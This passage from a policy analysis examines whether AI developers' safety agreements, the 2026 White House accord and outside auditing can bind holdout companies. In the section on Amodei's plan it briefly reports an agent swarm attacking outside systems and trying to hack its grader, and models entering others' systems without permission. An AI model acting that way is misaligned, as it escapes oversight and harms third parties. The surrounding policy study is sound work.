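Under such a law, a developer that lost its cover could not operate legally. The threat of losing its whole AI business might be enough to enforce even a norm on pacing. But most of that power would come from the legislature, which could use it to require the norm directly. If the leading developers controlled the mutual, they could also decide whether a smaller rival stayed in business. Trout sees the mutual as a way to protect safety cooperation from antitrust law, which critics of such cooperation would probably see as a reason to oppose it.

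### What employees have asked for

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,171 signatures. Axios later put the number above 1,200. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They did not threaten to stop working, and they asked nothing specific of their own employers.

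The first twenty names on the statement's website include several senior leaders.

| Employer | Signers among the first twenty | Most senior |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8 | Dario Amodei, chief executive |
| OpenAI and its foundation | 4 | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 4 | Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer |
| Meta | 3 | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of its AI division |
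| Thinking Machines | 1 | John Schulman, chief scientist |

The signers were prominent people, so the numbers don't show how each company's staff were divided. But Meta's signers were well placed. Besides Zhao, they included a vice president of AI research and the director of alignment and risk. Zuckerberg still declined to join the other leaders two months later. He was not necessarily overruling Meta's signers, because they had asked for government tools, and someone can want those while opposing a voluntary slowdown.

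The statement may have helped developers learn what others were willing to do. Schulman wrote that he signed partly because it would establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. In Andreoni and colleagues' laboratory experiment on tipping, polling members on their preferences did more than subsidies to move a group away from a bad norm. Four companies' leaders endorsed a slower pace within two months of the statement, although they may have had other reasons.

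### What employees can make a developer pay

Employees can pressure a developer by quitting, refusing certain work, or demanding more money to stay. California does not enforce noncompete agreements, so a researcher there can move to a rival immediately.

Employees can exert a lot of pressure by threatening to quit together, as OpenAI's staff did in November 2023. After the board removed Altman as chief executive, more than 700 employees, most of the company, threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman was back within days. The employees had a simple demand, and Microsoft was willing to hire them. But they were defending their chief executive, and it is much harder to unite employees behind a safety norm that might reduce the value of their shares.

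People who leave one at a time have less effect. In 2024, OpenAI disbanded its team for controlling future superhuman AI, and Jan Leike, one of its leaders, resigned and joined Anthropic. The developer loses some expertise when this happens. A laggard may also become less safe, because the people most likely to leave over safety are the ones who were arguing for it inside the company.

A poor safety reputation doesn't deter every researcher, either. Zhao left OpenAI for Meta in 2025 and signed the statement a year later, so concern about the pace of AI did not stop him from working for a company that later refused to slow down. Two careers are far too few to show how much safety matters to researchers when they choose an employer.

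Suppose 1,000 researchers would work for a developer with a bad safety record only if it paid each of them an extra $1 million a year. The extra pay would total $1 billion a year, which is enough to bind the developer to the testing norm but only a sixteenth of what pacing requires. Meta could cover that with less than 1% of its planned capital spending for 2026. Losing a team it couldn't replace quickly would hurt it more, because its next model might come out months late.

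Google's experience suggests that concessions to staff may not last once the employer has strong commercial reasons to abandon them. After employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a military AI project, the company promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* reports that Google took part in a $1.2 billion contract with Israel in 2021 and dismissed employees who protested against it, and that in 2025 Google dropped the promise, citing competition and a more complicated world.

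Employees may also support a competitor's norm. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Pentagon case. The brief could embarrass an employer that had accepted the Pentagon's terms, but it did not deprive that employer of any labor.

Employees may lose leverage over time. According to their own statement, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If so, researchers will become easier to replace just as the pace of research becomes most dangerous.

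### When common practice becomes the legal standard

A court can hold a developer to a norm it never accepted, because judges may treat industry practice as a guide to reasonable care, as they do in Canadian pollution cases. Wildeford, drawing on work by the researchers Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, explains that a practice can count in a negligence suit once it is common and experts generally approve of it, even if some companies don't follow it.

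Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of an accident that causes $50 billion of damage. If the accident happens, the developer has a 40% chance of losing in court if it ran the industry's usual tests and a 70% chance if it skipped them. Skipping the tests then adds $300 million a year to its expected legal costs, which is enough to make it follow the testing norm. If the accident would cause only $5 billion of damage, the added cost is $30 million a year and the developer would still refuse.

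The coalition doesn't need a precise share of the industry before courts can hold a laggard liable, and sometimes it may not need a majority. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking radios that could have warned them of a storm, although most of the industry did not supply them. The judge said that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. But a plaintiff can more easily argue that a precaution is reasonable if most companies already take it.

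Liability works best for specific precautions. A victim can point to a test that would have caught the fault, but would find it very hard to prove that an accident happened because a developer released its models too quickly. Trout adds that courts may be unable to trace some disasters to any one developer, especially when many AI agents interact. The threat of a lawsuit is also weak if the damage exceeds everything the company owns, or if managers expect to have left before one is filed.

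### The levers compared

A holdout could face all of these costs at once. In the examples above, it would lose $200 million in profit from departing customers and pay $200 million more for insurance, $1 billion more in salaries and $300 million more in expected legal costs. The total of $1.7 billion is more than eight times the cost of the testing norm, but about a tenth of the penalty that pacing requires. This total is somewhat too high, because insurance would cover some of the legal costs.

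| Lever | Who holds it | Who must act together | How fast it works | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public purchasing | Government agencies | One large agency can act alone | Days to impose, months or years in court | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic, which kept its limits |
| Corporate purchasing | Business customers | Customers with 4% of sales for the testing norm; even all of them are too few for pacing | When contracts come up for renewal | Over 100 customers raised doubts with Anthropic after the Pentagon acted |
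| Voluntary insurance | Insurers | Most insurers, or a holdout can use a lax one | Usually at yearly renewal | Exclusions spread in 2026 but don't single out careless developers |
| Compulsory insurance | Legislators and approved insurers | A single insurer, if the law allows no other | Slow to enact, then quick | INPO and NEIL, with a regulator behind them |
| Talent | Researchers and engineers | Most of a company's staff, or a team it can't replace | Days, if another employer is ready | OpenAI's staff helped restore Altman; Google dropped its weapons pledge |
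| Liability | Courts and injured people | Enough developers to make a practice common | Years after an accident, sooner if lawyers or insurers react | Courts consider industry practice in other fields |

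## Whether agreements among AI developers have drawn in holdouts, 2023 to 2026

AI developers have made safety agreements with each other and with governments since 2023. Their record is a more direct test of whether a coalition's norms can bind holdouts than the records of chemicals, payment cards or ozone. The main agreements before September 2026 are below, along with a California law that applies to companies whether or not they joined one.

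| Agreement or law | Who accepted it | Who stayed out | What it required | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, then nine more | xAI | Testing before release, protecting models from theft | None |
| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, then Amazon and Meta | xAI | Joint safety research | Missing what members share |
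| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, then four more | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba | Publishing a policy on severe risks | None |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others | Meta; xAI signed one chapter of three | Documentation, copyright and safety measures | Proving compliance with the law another way |
| California's SB 53, in force from January 2026 | No signature needed | Nobody it covers | Publishing a safety framework and following it | Up to $1 million per violation |

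### Promises without penalties

The White House commitments gained signatories quickly. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed the following summer. But most of the newcomers, such as Adobe and Salesforce, weren't racing to build the most capable models. Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, was in that race but didn't sign.

Signatories also faced no penalty for breaking their promises. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and three colleagues graded all sixteen on what they had made public. The average company earned a little over half of the available points, while OpenAI earned 83%. Eleven companies got no points for protecting their models' weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. A company can guard its weights well without telling anyone, so the grades partly measure openness. Still, the signatories' behavior varied so widely that signing can't explain much of it.

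Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research, ten months after its founding, but they may have been latecomers rather than holdouts. In 2025 the Forum's members agreed to share information about threats to their models, and they can keep that information from outsiders. Carraro and Siniscalco thought that this kind of benefit could enlarge a coalition. But a company can join the Forum without accepting any limit on how fast it builds models.

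The companies that signed at the Seoul summit promised to publish policies explaining which abilities would make a model too dangerous and what they would do about it. This time xAI signed, and so did the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The policies were due by February 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve of them that December. That left eight of the twenty signatories, including Z.ai, without a published policy ten months after the deadline.

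METR's first comparison of AI developers' safety policies, in August 2024, covered only three, and a later one covered twelve. The Seoul commitments probably contributed to the nine added, which include Meta's and xAI's, though companies also had reason to expect laws in Europe and California. The twelve policies vary a lot in depth.

| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 |
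| Some internal or external oversight | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Conditions for stopping a release | 9 |
| Conditions for stopping development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Some of the commitments are also loosely worded. xAI's policy describes thresholds that the company "may utilize". Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold and could not be made safe, but it sets its thresholds by what a model would "uniquely enable", so it could arguably release a dangerous model if a rival had already released one with the same ability.

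### When a law stands behind the text

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and respect copyright, and developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce severe risks. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Signatories to its safety chapter agree to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached. Meta refused to sign the code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. xAI signed the safety chapter but objected that other parts of the code would harm innovation.

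Meta loses little by refusing the code. It has to show some other way that it complies with the Act, and it can expect more questions from the European Commission. Violating the Act can bring a fine of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue. Meta's revenue in 2024 was about $164 billion, so its maximum fine would have been nearly $5 billion. That is about 25 times the cost of the testing norm in the earlier examples, but less than a third of the penalty that pacing would require.

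Meta's refusal to sign the European code is poor evidence that the norm failed to bind it. A company can stay out of the coalition and still find it cheaper to do most of what the code requires. There is little evidence so far, because the Commission was due to start enforcing the legal duties behind the code only in August 2026. A developer can also withhold a product from Europe, as Meta did with one of its models in 2024.

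California's SB 53 is a law, so developers it covers cannot opt out by refusing to sign. It applies to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework that includes thresholds for catastrophic risk. They must also report serious incidents to the state.

SB 53's maximum fine is far too small to bind a large developer to an expensive norm. Even a hundred violations would cost only half as much as following the $200 million testing norm for a year. The law probably binds developers anyway, because most had already published something similar and each can choose its own thresholds. But ignoring a published policy, which only broke a promise in 2024, was illegal by 2026. The earlier coalition may have helped, since legislators can more easily require a practice that most leading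 companies already follow.

### Pledges that wait for other pledges

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published a letter calling on all AI labs to pause training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

A *conditional pledge* is a promise to act if others do. Felstead reports that in 2026 Anthropic said it would expect to slow or temporarily halt its work if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It wanted several well-funded labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check on the others. The labs would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

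A developer that makes such a pledge tells its rivals that it would match their restraint. That could matter a great deal in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a leader may keep racing only because it expects no response if it slows down. But if every developer makes the same pledge, they can all keep it and go on racing, because none has promised to slow down first.

Suppose there are five developers. A and B will each slow down once two others have, C and D once three others have, and E never will. Nobody slows down, because each of the first four is waiting for others to go first. If the pledges took effect together, as under a minimum participation clause, A, B, C and D would all slow down, because each would be joined by three others.

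If D will slow down only if all four others do, E's refusal keeps D racing. That leaves C with only two companions, so C drops out. A and B then have only each other, and they drop out too. E's refusal and D's demand for unanimity are enough to keep all five racing, although four of them were willing to slow down on some terms.

Real pledges are vaguer than this. If Meta and Moonshot, which both trailed the leaders in late 2026, count as near the frontier, either can prevent Anthropic's condition from being met. The condition also can't be met until someone can verify a slowdown. A developer could make a conditional pledge because it expects the condition never to be met, and outsiders would have trouble detecting that motive.

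Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety policy has allowed the company to relax some of its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Under a policy like this, one careless release can be enough to make other developers less careful, whereas restraint based on pledges like Anthropic's can't spread until some developer goes first.

### Amodei's plan and the replies

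In the summer of 2026 the industry learned that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over much of the internet.

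Other companies had similar problems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models got into other organizations' systems without permission, and that Meta disclosed a testing incident. Amodei wanted every leading developer to act as if the OpenAI incident had been its own. The chemical makers had reached a similar view of their shared reputation around the time of Bhopal.

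Amodei published his plan on September 12. It has three steps, and each needs more cooperation than the one before.

1. Each developer gives resident evaluators ongoing access. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
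3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. According to ABC News, Amodei thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to reach, and that required testing before release would be harder.

The plan partly avoids the problem of each developer waiting for the others, because Anthropic took the first step unconditionally. Anthropic also gives up fairly little by taking that step, which Amodei considered the key to verifying any later agreement on pace. Rather than rely on Anthropic's example alone, he also called on governments to require resident evaluators at other companies.

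Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, and said it needn't wait for legislation. Musk's support was more general. *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026) also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among those who endorsed Amodei's call. These replies came close to fitting the critical-mass view, in which a norm spreads by example, but only OpenAI's included a definite promise.

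Mark Zuckerberg declined the proposal within days, arguing that each lab already has reason to be careful. Microsoft's position was less clear. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, called the industry's shift responsible and said he and Zuckerberg had both come around to it. But Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* that neither Microsoft nor Meta had publicly accepted the proposal.

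Refusing did Meta and Microsoft no visible harm and may have protected them from a lawsuit. The subscribers' antitrust suit of September 18 named the four companies whose leaders had endorsed a slower pace, but not Meta or Microsoft. The penalty *P* for refusing may therefore have been negative for a short time.

### The White House accord

Eleven days after the suit, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence." Zuckerberg reportedly wrote it. According to Stan, the idea came from his conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Nvidia's Jensen Huang and sent around a draft, and Huang helped win over the other guests before a White House lunch on September 29. Meta declined to comment.

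Zuckerberg and Huang signed, as did Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They agreed to set up four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

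The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord had no penalties and, at first, no deadlines. The next table compares it with what Amodei had proposed.

| | Amodei's plan | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Outside scrutiny | Resident evaluators with ongoing, employee-like access | An auditor or evaluator, with no stated level of access |
| Pace of development | Limits on the rate of unchecked progress | No limits |
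| Law | Governments should require evaluators | Laws may make sense eventually |
| Support by the end of September | Two developers on evaluators, four on a slower pace | Six companies |

The signatories understood the accord differently. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. His adviser David Sacks treated the matter as largely settled, while Amodei stressed that the accord was only "a start". Zuckerberg also called it "a start", but described an agreement the whole industry could accept. The same day, OpenAI launched products designed to make its AI more persistent and independent.

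In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball saw the accord as a sign that the United States would stick with self-regulation. But Chen reports that 26 state attorneys general urged Congress to pass laws on AI safety and transparency without shielding the leading companies from competition.

The White House gave the accord some official backing. On October 4 Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, to be led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the FTC chair, Andrew Ferguson (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). By the middle of the month it had told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The warning didn't name a penalty, but Ferguson's agency can investigate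 companies, so developers might reasonably have taken the warning more seriously than one from a rival.

### What the signatories did next

Anthropic moved first. On October 15, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which will publish its findings. Anthropic cited its September promise and the accord. It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture and holding early talks with others, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received workspace and company equipment, but that Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive findings from what they publish.

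OpenAI took longer and gave narrower access. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time for OpenAI to fix problems before assessors publish them. The company named its first four groups on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Known terms |
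|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers without being caught | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within agreed limits |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behavior | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

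The details on Apollo, METR and Goodfire come from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and those on Transluce come from its own *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Several researchers said this was far less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantive. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it on its own, but it can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

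OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for such work and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The company had called the program a first phase, so critics may be judging the program early.

Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible assessors. He thought the program plausibly satisfied the accord but fell short of Altman's promise of employee-like access. OpenAI's announcement cited the accord and left out the promise. If Mowshowitz is right, the broad agreement may have weakened a deeper commitment by giving OpenAI an easier standard to meet. But OpenAI could also have found full access impractical and scaled it back even without an accord.

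On December 3 the task force met all six signatories, who accepted their first deadlines. The list comes from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical controls |
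| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have a board committee review compliance |

The commitments were still voluntary, and the auditors had no deadline for finishing their work. The companies promised only that they "will aim to" hold the board review on time, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

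The six companies had started from different positions. The middle column below is based on METR's December 2025 comparison, using DeepMind's policy for Google and xAI's for SpaceX.

| Signatory | Did its earlier policy say when to stop development? | Outside evaluation after the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | METR in its offices, plus SecureBio and Accenture |
| OpenAI | Yes | Four pilot assessments |
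| Google | Yes | Agreed to hire an auditor by December 31 |
| Meta | Yes | Agreed to hire an auditor by December 31 |
| Nvidia | Yes | Agreed to hire an auditor by December 31 |
| SpaceX | No | Agreed to hire an auditor by December 31 |

All six companies had already published policies that mentioned some form of oversight, though often only as an intention to explore it. The accord turned that intention into a task with a deadline, which is a modest increase in depth. On halting development, five of the six companies had already committed to more in their own policies than the accord required.

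### Tipping, or a wider coalition that asks for less

Someone who believes in a critical mass could see September 2026 as the start of tipping. On September 12 two developers had promised to let outsiders check their safety work, and by September 29 six companies had. Meta's chief executive went from refusing one agreement to reportedly writing another. The terms then got stricter in December, much as the ozone treaty's modest initial cuts got stricter once countries had joined. The run of incidents may have helped by making it embarrassing to refuse all outside checks, particularly for Meta, which had reported one of its own.

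The other reading is that the coalition grew because its norm became weaker. Zuckerberg had refused a coordinated slowdown, and the accord doesn't contain one, so Meta was still a holdout on pacing in the sense that mattered in September. He had argued that each lab should take responsibility for moving safely, and under the accord each company runs its own controls, hires its own auditor and answers to its own board. He could therefore write and sign it without changing his mind about anything.

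The White House lunch makes the signatures even harder to interpret. Suppose outside audits cost a company $20 million a year, but signing earns it the president's goodwill, which is worth $30 million a year because his administration awards contracts and sets export rules. The company would then sign even if no other developer did. If other developers were in the same position, a long list of signatories would not be evidence that the size of the coalition had drawn them in.

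The companies that didn't sign are also a problem for the tipping account, which predicts that the remaining outsiders will join. Microsoft and Amazon stayed out in September, and the same six met the task force in December. Two months is a short time, and both companies had published safety policies, so they may have seen no need to join. But nobody is known to have made it harder for them to stay out.

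The earlier agreements also fit the second reading. Membership grew fastest where joining required little change. Meta's rejection of the European code is the clearest case of a developer refusing under pressure. Signing would have burdened the company, and the law let it comply in another way. None of these agreements provides an example of a developer that refused a demanding norm and later accepted an equally demanding version because its rivals had.

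The second reading therefore explains more of what had happened by early December. Companies may still be tipping toward the narrower norm of letting an outsider inspect their safety work, and the auditors due by December 31 will provide better evidence. If Meta, Google, Nvidia and SpaceX give these auditors access close to what METR has at Anthropic, the September promises will have spread to companies that never made them. Audits that only check that the right committees exist would be much more like the chemical industry's early reviews of its members' procedures.
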